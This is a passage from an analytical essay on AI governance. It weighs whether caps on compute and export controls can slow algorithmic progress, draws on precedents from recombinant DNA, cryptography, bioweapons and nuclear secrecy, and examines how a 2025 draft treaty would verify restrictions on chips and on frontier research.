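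Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls probably won't slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for the necessary experiments. Eight H100s fit in one server and cost about $270,000. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable because no known method could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

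But the demands are rising. Among the improvements that took significant compute, total FLOP grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware more than doubled each year. Computing power per dollar grew by only about 30% a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue, a typical improvement in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A cap at that level might slow research, and it would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

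The study has several weaknesses, most of which Barnett acknowledges. It counts the experiments in published papers but not the failed attempts that came before them, or the later work that showed whether a method still helped in much larger models. It also leaves out whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret, and everything after pretraining. These gaps make it look as if research needed less compute than it did. But researchers had no reason to save compute, and under a cap they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

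### Methods that pay off only in large models

A discovery that takes little computing to make may still be of little use to someone without a large cluster. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where algorithmic gains since 2012 had come from. They trained small Transformers and removed later improvements one at a time to see how much more compute the model needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

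That is nowhere near the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues therefore compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that they replaced, at several sizes. The larger the training run, the greater the Transformer's advantage. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023 (the largest models used far more), the trend gives these gains:

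- 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7 from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data (the "Chinchilla" rule)
- 2.6 from everything else they counted

These factors multiply to a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period may have been just 20 times, less than the gain from better chips.

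Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Without large training runs, developers would lose much of the benefit of methods like the Transformer, and researchers might not notice that such methods were valuable. But the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figure of 352 depends on extending the LSTM trend by about five orders of magnitude. The study also doesn't cover training after pretraining or experiments with better data.

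Its results conflict less with Barnett's than they first appear to. The Transformer took little computing to invent and then became far more valuable as developers trained larger models. A cap therefore would not have prevented its invention, and would have removed most of the benefit only if it had been very low. The estimated gain is in the thousands at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which four H100s can perform in 100 days. A worldwide cap today might deprive developers of methods that only help above 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, but they would keep the large gains they already have.

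### Does a shortage of compute hold back research?

People who train large models often say that researchers need large experiments to find better methods. A researcher who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, quoted in Epoch AI's essay, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some important methods would also have seemed pointless if researchers had tried them only on small models. GPT-2 would probably have gained little from reasoning training, for instance, but later models gained a great deal. A research team with eight chips could come up with such an idea and drop it because it didn't help a small model.

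However, Epoch AI's essay notes that models improved considerably in 2025 even though training compute grew little, and suggests that better data is the more likely explanation. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a series of experiments published in September 2026, supports this view. It paired public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public data from each of those years, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was a factor of 1.57 a year.

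Much of that work was filtering web pages, which a small team can test in small runs, so a cap on hardware would do little to stop it. However, the experiments were far too small to show which gains carry over to frontier models, and a large model may need careful filtering less than a small one. The supply of web pages is also finite, so filtering can't keep producing gains forever.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that nobody outside the leading companies knows how much their research depends on compute. The evidence suggests that a cap would slow the discovery of methods for very large models much more than it would slow work on reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities. A cap would therefore help a government that is worried about what the next generation of models could do, but it would help much less if the government is worried that more and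 more people can build today's models.

### Training across scattered sites

A developer who needs a lot of compute doesn't necessarily need it in one place. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so developers have put them in the same building. Newer methods require much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between one developer using several large clusters and a community of volunteers contributing their own machines. Large developers mainly want the first so that they can combine several data centres. The second could involve many owners, each with little hardware.

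Startups have pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread over several continents, according to Ansari. Llama 3.1 405B is 40 times as large, and it was unclear in 2025 whether such scattered training could keep up with the frontier. Scattered training doesn't reduce the total number of calculations, so the developer still needs as many chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore think export controls remain relevant, even though scattered training makes runs harder to detect and shut down.

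Rules that depend on finding big data centres would be weakened most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. It recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. It also suggests restricting how fast data can leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, which takes little outside communication, but could not usefully join a larger training run.

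Barnett's *The Closing Window* adds that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the size at which monitoring begins, though each step makes the system more intrusive. Ansari cites a sceptic, Mueller, who considers the approach unrealistic because AI computing is simply distributed computing, and a state would have to control all distributed computing to govern it. This objection is overstated while advanced AI chips still come from a few factories, but it would become much stronger if dangerous models could be trained on ordinary computers.

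### How long a hardware control can work alone

Barnett's *The Closing Window* estimates that a government that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research as well. How soon it would need them depends on how far below the danger level it sets its limit. Suppose it allows training runs up to a tenth of the compute that a dangerous capability requires today. That margin would last:

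- about 7 months if requirements fall by a factor of 60 a year
- 1 year at a factor of 10
- 2 years at a factor of 3
- 5 years at the factor of 1.57 found in the small experiments with public data

A hundredfold margin would last twice as long as a tenfold one, but the limit would affect many more harmless users from the start. "A few months" is therefore right only if the limit has little margin or the fastest estimates hold. It is more reasonable to expect one to two years for each factor of ten in the margin.

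The limit would slow progress somewhat, because the largest experiments would stop and nobody would train stronger models for others to distil. If the computing needed then fell by a factor of 3 each year instead of 10, the margin would last two years instead of one. Since a server with eight chips is enough for much of the research, a limit on hardware probably could not stop progress altogether unless it covered even small equipment that nobody can reliably find.

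Export controls meant to preserve a lead can stay effective longer without restrictions on research, because better methods also help American developers. The controls work as long as the United States keeps its advantage in chips and Chinese developers cannot make up for it by learning from American models.

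## Past attempts to restrict research: genetics, cryptography, biological weapons and nuclear physics

Governments and scientists have tried several times to restrict research, with more success in some fields than in others, though people who would rather regulate chips often assume that governments can't do it. These attempts matter because limits on hardware may stop working within a few years unless governments also slow research.

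### Recombinant DNA: a pause that scientists chose

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists feared that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut.

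This work needed only ordinary laboratories, so an outsider could have seen almost none of it, but other biologists knew much more. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that one of Berg's graduate students talked about the plan at a workshop in June 1971. Later that month a microbiologist at the workshop telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed part of the experiment.

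By 1974 a new enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA. That July, Berg and a small group of colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that there are no known violations.

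The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists, 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that work could resume with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had helped to launch the pause. A day later a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

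The NIH issued its full guidelines in 1976. They assigned each type of experiment to one of four levels of physical protection, from normal good practice to airlocks and showers on exit. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress considered several bills but passed none, and the NIH did not relax the rules much until the end of 1978.

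Scientists had several reasons to comply. They and their staff would have been the first to fall ill. The leading researchers knew one another, and anyone who broke the rules could hardly have published the results. The NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withdraw the money. Cobb (2025) also argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the participants at Asilomar accepted their own rules because they expected the government's to be harsher.

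Shared norms alone might not have been enough. A few years earlier, the NIH began sharing certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed a promise to take precautions, and Fredrickson notes that some did not keep it. The pause was also short and covered few experiments. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were small. Even so, Berg said in 1977 that he did not know whether he would do the same again, according to the magazine Distillations. The case is good evidence that scientists can accept a brief pause and lasting safety rules, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept a permanent ban.

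AI resembles this case in that fairly few people do the most important work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, and that their skills are rare. But leading AI companies pay for research with revenue and investors' money, so no public agency can discipline them by withdrawing a grant. A government could instead order cloud companies to refuse to rent them chips. This would block large experiments but not those that need only a single server.

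Commercial rivalry is also much stronger in AI. Shortly before Asilomar, Stanford and another university had secretly applied for a patent on a key genetic technique. Berg was horrified, and Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. In AI, such interests are public. An open letter in March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did so.

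### Cryptography: licences to publish code

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the advanced work on cryptography. When university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had reason to worry that its targets would use them.

The first attempts to stop publication of cryptography research failed. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that researchers who presented cryptography papers at an international meeting might break arms export rules, but the researchers presented their papers anyway. A year later the government ordered a computer scientist in Wisconsin to keep secret an invention he had tried to patent, then withdrew the order after protests. In the early 1980s the NSA settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it their papers before publication and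 were free to ignore its advice.

The government still had its export rules, which treated encryption software as a weapon. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The program filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, instructions in English for writing it, and even the academic paper about it. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after Bernstein sued.

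The rules had odd boundaries. Anyone could export a book containing encryption code, but needed a licence to export the same code on a disk. Posting the code on the internet also counted as exporting it, because foreigners could read it there. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short string of characters that is hard to turn back into the message. Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to show how easily a programmer could build an encryption system from a hash function.

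The Ninth Circuit, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), decided in his favour by two votes to one. The judges of this federal appeals court treated the licence as a prior restraint, a legal barrier that stops someone from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. US courts allow such licensing only under strict conditions:

- Officials must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
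- The government must go to court to stop publication, and must prove its case there.

The encryption rules failed this test. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but they could refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused could not appeal to a court.

The government argued that it was regulating the function of code rather than its expression, because a program can control a computer. The majority answered that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The dissenting judge thought most people who export encryption code want to use it and have no interest in reading it. That is probably true of most users, but it was not true of Bernstein, whose program was incomplete and could not encrypt anything by itself.

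The decision is a weak precedent. The majority stressed that it was not protecting all software, and the court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, as *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) records. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department let people publish encryption source code online without a licence, provided they told the government where it was. That spring, another appeals court held that the US constitution protects source code as speech.

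The controls had more effect on products than on ideas. For years American companies sold foreign customers software with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Large companies obeyed the controls because they had a lot to lose, but lobbied hard to change them as foreign competitors began to sell stronger products. Individuals were much harder to control. The federal government investigated Phil Zimmermann for years over PGP, an encryption program that had spread across the internet, but never charged him. His supporters later printed the program's code in books, exported them legally, and had volunteers in Europe scan the pages.

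Researchers publish AI methods in papers and source code too, so an American law that required permission to publish them would face similar objections. A law against running certain experiments might be easier to defend because, like the NIH guidelines, it would restrict experiments, not publication. Chips are physical goods, and courts have long let governments control their export. Model weights, which the United States briefly tried to control, fall somewhere between publications and chips. They are a kind of software, but people cannot read them like source code, so the Ninth Circuit's main argument would help their owners less.

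Leading AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so a government would need less force to keep these methods from spreading than it needed against academic cryptographers who wanted to publish. But secrecy would not stop the companies from using the methods themselves. Free-speech law also does not prevent restrictions in countries such as China, where the government can forbid publication.

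### Biological weapons: a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It does not ban defensive research, and it has no inspection system. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, explains why many governments believe nobody can monitor compliance. Companies make medicines, cheese and beer with the same kinds of laboratories and fermentation tanks that a weapons programme would use. The buildings look ordinary in satellite photographs, and even inside them it is hard to tell peaceful work from military work.

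The Soviet Union was among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention. It had ordered a new weapons programme the year before, and in 1973 it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, to run much of it. The whole programme had 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 staff. Many of Biopreparat's sites also made medicines for people and animals, which helped to hide their weapons work.

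In 1975, the year of the Asilomar meeting, a secret Soviet council approved a plan to genetically alter disease-causing microbes. According to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme. Nobody discussed biological weapons at the meeting. David Baltimore, an organiser, later said that they had believed, "somewhat naively", that everyone was keeping to the treaty (Jacobsen, 2026, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War*).

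The government kept the secret by telling each scientist as little as possible. New recruits thought they were doing ordinary medical research and were not allowed to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. At the next level they learned the work was for defence against American weapons, and only later that it was for attack. They lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, the security service watched them constantly, and few could travel abroad. Many objected to the work, but they were afraid to leave and had no independent newspaper to tell.

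Foreign governments did get clues. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk after workers failed to replace a filter, and dozens of people died. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Within a year four Soviet informants had given US military intelligence accounts that contradicted this explanation, but the truth did not come out until 1992, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. No senior member of the programme defected until 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Smithson reports that work essentially stopped in 1991 because the Soviet economy collapsed, not because of the treaty.

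Iraq had a much smaller programme, with about 500 staff, which United Nations inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons, converted its main factory to make pesticide, and threatened its scientists with execution if they talked. The inspectors still forced it to admit in 1995 that it had produced biological agents. They found the hidden research programme partly by tracking its supplies. One of their best clues was a purchase of about 40 tons of nutrients for growing bacteria, officially for the Ministry of Health but far more than Iraq's hospitals could use. However, the inspectors needed four years, even though Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions. Few countries would voluntarily give inspectors so much access.

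AI research is like biological research in that the same people and equipment can do harmless or dangerous work, but it may be even easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* judges it harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. The Soviet Union kept a programme of about 65,000 people secret for years, so a closed state could probably hide a group big enough to do serious AI research. Matching the results of the largest American companies in secret would be harder, because the state would also need to hide a lot of chips.

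### Nuclear weapons: the attempt to keep ideas secret

Physicists tried to restrict nuclear research before governments did. In 1939 a few asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany, according to Time's *Doomsday*. A French team published anyway. Scientists cooperated better once the war began. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that after researchers in California discovered plutonium in December 1940, they sent two letters to a leading physics journal, but the details were not published until after the war.

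The halt in publication was also a clue to the secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. Inspectors could likewise look more closely at a country whose best AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, though this would be a weaker clue because AI companies already publish less than they used to.

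After the war, the United States wrote secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and about making nuclear material or using it for energy, unless the government has released it. Under the "born classified" doctrine, such information is secret from the start, even if a private citizen worked it out without seeing any government document. Goodale explains in *‘Born Classified’* (1979) that the government does not have to show that anybody leaked it. According to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), officials had last used this power over private work in 2001.

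The doctrine's main test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had never had access to secret documents, wrote an article for *The Progressive* magazine about how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government sued to stop publication. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), sided with the government. The judge reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would harm press freedom, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war.

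The judge found that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let somebody build one in a basement, since a bomb also requires a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled people. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb at the time, 26 years after the first American test by the court's count, and the judge thought even a delay could be very valuable. Supporters of chip controls make the same argument about delay.

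The ban lasted about six months. According to EBSCO, an investigator for the magazine's side found technical reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of a government laboratory's library, and officials responded by reclassifying the reports and closing the library. Officials also declared several letters about the case secret, and newspapers printed them. The Justice Department gave up in September, a day after a Wisconsin newspaper published one of these letters in full, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The Progressive then published Morland's article.

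Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the secret was really a secret if Morland could uncover it without access to classified documents. The lawsuit itself also attracted people who wanted to prove that the information was public. A government that tried to suppress a particular AI method would probably have the same problem, because it would have to tell people, at least roughly, what they may not publish.

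Yet the knowledge spread much further than the bombs did. Since 1979 only India and North Korea have announced tests of a hydrogen bomb. Secrecy can't explain why so few countries have. Many never wanted such a weapon, but a hydrogen bomb also needs an ordinary nuclear bomb to set it off, and that bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

### Counting uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not using their nuclear material to build them. It works much like an accountant:

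1. The country declares all its nuclear material and where it is.
2. The operator of each site records what arrives, what leaves and what remains.
3. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements and samples.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anybody has moved the material.

For each site, inspectors add the nuclear material there at the start to what arrived, then subtract what left and what remains. The result is the "material unaccounted for", which should be close to zero. The IAEA assumes a country might build a bomb with 8 kg of plutonium, or with highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the type of uranium atom that bombs need.

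Large plants that separate plutonium are hard to check because measurements are never exact. If a plant separates 8,000 kg a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1%, they could miss 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely heavily on seals and cameras.

The system has failed in other ways. Before 1991, Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium while inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. The IAEA later sought wider access to other sites. In 1992, inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. The discovery gave other countries an early warning but did not stop North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

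This is the closest precedent for controlling AI chips instead of ideas, but the two differ in several ways.

| | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | About 29,000 H100s to complete 10^26 FLOP in 100 days |
| Change over time | Small, because physics sets a minimum | Falls every year as methods improve |
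| How inspectors count it | By weighing and sampling | As separate items with serial numbers |
| Harmless uses | Few | Most uses |
| Useful life | Thousands of years | A few years for the most advanced work |
| Copying the result | Each new bomb needs more material | Anyone who has the model's file can copy it |

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which can stick to the inside of pipes. But inspectors would have to start with many millions of chips that companies have already sold, and their count would need to be very accurate. If they lost track of 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, the missing chips could carry out about seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. An early mistake would matter less after a few years, though, because chips soon become outdated, while missing plutonium stays dangerous for centuries.

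A bigger problem is that chips also have harmless uses. Most nuclear power stations use uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90%, so inspectors can test a sample and allow one but forbid the other. But an H100 chip used to answer customers' questions is identical to one used to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would have to check what each large group of chips was being used for, or else limit chips for everybody.

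New research also does little to weaken controls on nuclear material. A better bomb design might need somewhat less plutonium, but the amount required doesn't fall by two-thirds every year. Material controls could therefore remain useful for decades after the government dropped its case against The Progressive. Better methods weaken controls on AI chips much faster.

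## A 2025 draft treaty that restricts both chips and research

A lasting limit on AI would therefore have to restrict research as well as chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, has drafted a treaty that does both. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task) until researchers know how to make it safe. They fear it could otherwise cause human extinction, and think the halt may have to last for decades.

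### What the treaty would ban

The draft sets its limits far below the thresholds in current laws:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and DeepSeek's V3 took about three times as much.
- A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who first check the code.
- Models that exist when the treaty takes effect may keep running, but nobody may train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.
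- Owners must keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can watch. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.
- Inspectors track every new AI chip from the fab to one of these facilities. If they can't monitor a fab, it has to stop making AI chips.

The treaty also restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
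- ways to train a model across scattered sites outside the monitored facilities
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The last two resemble the ban on chip research that Gwern considered in 2012. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. A technical body would decide which restricted work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

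The United States and China would run the agreement through a council where each would have a veto, and could admit others later. Countries that stayed outside could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them. If any country seemed to be building superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

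### Why the treaty restricts both

A ban on research alone would let developers keep building stronger models by using today's methods with more chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make that compute three times as effective, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Even a perfect ban on research would only reduce that growth to fivefold.

A limit on chips alone has the opposite weakness. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep out of inspectors' sight, would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming the chips run at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. But if methods improve threefold a year, after three years the same 16 chips could match that two-year run in 27 days. Inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could do this and think it would be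 wrong to try.

Progress may also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. A steady decline would give governments time to lower their limits, but a jump might not. An entirely different approach to AI could need so few chips that the limits would never affect it.

The chip and research restrictions would also help enforce each other. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so someone who secretly found a better method with a few chips would have trouble using it in a large monitored data centre, because inspectors would see it in the code.

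### How inspectors would find and check the chips

Countries would look for the largest clusters first. For each cluster size, the table shows how long a run of 10^24 FLOP would take, when Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to have registered the cluster, and which evidence would most help a foreign government that doubts the official figures.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Most useful evidence for foreign governments |
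|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records, inspections |
| 10,000 | About a day | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers |

For most cluster sizes, the authorities would register a cluster about when it could finish its first banned run. This schedule is more realistic than the treaty's, which gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit.

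The methods for finding large sites are straightforward. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, for example, because a smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data centre and could be used to hide one. For small clusters, governments could offer to buy the chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored building and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

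That uncertainty matters because the treaty's threshold is so low. A thousand H100s are about one part in 20,000 of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet they could finish a banned training run in 12 days. The low threshold provides a safety margin in case training methods improve, but it also means inspectors must find clusters that satellites cannot detect.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what they are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which the owner records every job, inspectors rerun a sample of them, and the owner shows that the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes one H100 about 700,000 hours at 40% of its peak speed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days, so it would have to account for more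 than 97% of them to rule out such a run. With 100,000 H100s, it would have to account for more than 99.7%. Nobody has yet shown that this works against a government determined to cheat. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off.

### How inspectors would check research

In June 2026 Scher followed up with *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which lists 28 ways to enforce the treaty's research restrictions or check compliance with them.

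| Target | Number of methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Organisations known to have the necessary skills | 12 | Resident auditors, review of code by AI, advance registration of research plans |
| Monitored chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, checking what people ask models to do |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing the release of models that can do AI research |

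Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most useful against secret projects. The treaty would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. Governments could also pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scientists in a secret AI project might also come forward because they fear superintelligence.

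Interviews would work best if they were routine. American and Chinese officials would question people who used to do restricted research, perhaps with an observer from the researcher's own country. A lie detector test might give officials a reason to investigate further, but scientists have not established that these tests are reliable.

A company such as OpenAI could keep running its existing models, but it would have auditors in its offices, much as US nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. To protect trade secrets, an AI system could check all the company's code and report only possible violations to inspectors. Inspectors would need to be sure that the company had given the system all its code and had not found a way to make it miss violations.

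Inspectors could also test new models. If a model performed better than its declared compute and methods could explain, somebody might have used banned research. Such a result could justify an investigation but not prove a violation, because nobody can predict precisely how capable a model will be.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and signed statements from employees need no new technology, so governments could start using them sooner than methods for verifying what a chip computes, which need years of development. But they produce weaker evidence, because inspectors can check a count of chips against factory records and have no comparable total for ideas. If everyone in a secret laboratory keeps quiet, interviews elsewhere may reveal nothing, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

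### How visible is frontier research?

Most of today's leading AI researchers work for a handful of companies and need large clusters to find out whether an idea still helps in a large model. People who prefer to regulate chips often picture a researcher working alone with a computer instead. Scher and colleagues roughly estimated how many people a government might have to watch.

| Group | Rough number |
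|---|---|
| People whom one industry research leader would trust to build a frontier model with a huge compute budget | Under 150 |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip and chipmaking companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Several million to tens of millions |

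These figures are informal. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in publications on six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, then raised the total to 5,000 to allow for companies that do not publish such lists. The lists probably include some people who did little research, and may omit others who matter.

A list of 5,000 people is short for a security service, and many of the names are already public. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret project unnoticed. But a state that had already assembled its team could hide it, because the team can be small. DeepSeek listed only 199 authors on its V3 paper.

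Scher expects a ban to reduce the world's effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. He calls this estimate informal and speculative, and it depends on credible enforcement. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a tenfold safety margin that would otherwise last one to two years would last 10 to 20 years with 10% of the effort. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers now duplicate much of one another's work. A tenth of 5,000 people is also 500, more than twice the number of authors on DeepSeek's paper, so a single state project could account for all the remaining effort.

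Outsiders can learn a lot about a company's research when it cooperates. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR internal data on its research, including test results for unreleased models, and let it interview employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders could easily have missed this, because the acceleration is much less clear in the models Anthropic has released, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

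The public still cannot check METR's conclusion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. International inspectors would have the same problem, because a detailed report on banned research could help others do it.

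Frontier research is therefore fairly visible to an inspector with access to the company, but much less visible to outsiders. The same is true of what happens on the chips in a data centre.

### When AI systems do the research

Both halves of the treaty assume that people do most AI research, which is becoming less true. METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Progress appears to be about twice as fast as before, but the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and the tests behind the estimate may exaggerate progress because they favour tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use AI mostly as an assistant, but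 METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

The treaty's restrictions on research would be harder to enforce if AI could replace human experts. A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts, but it would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. A list of 5,000 researchers would be much less useful, and there would be few potential whistleblowers because the project would have hardly any staff.

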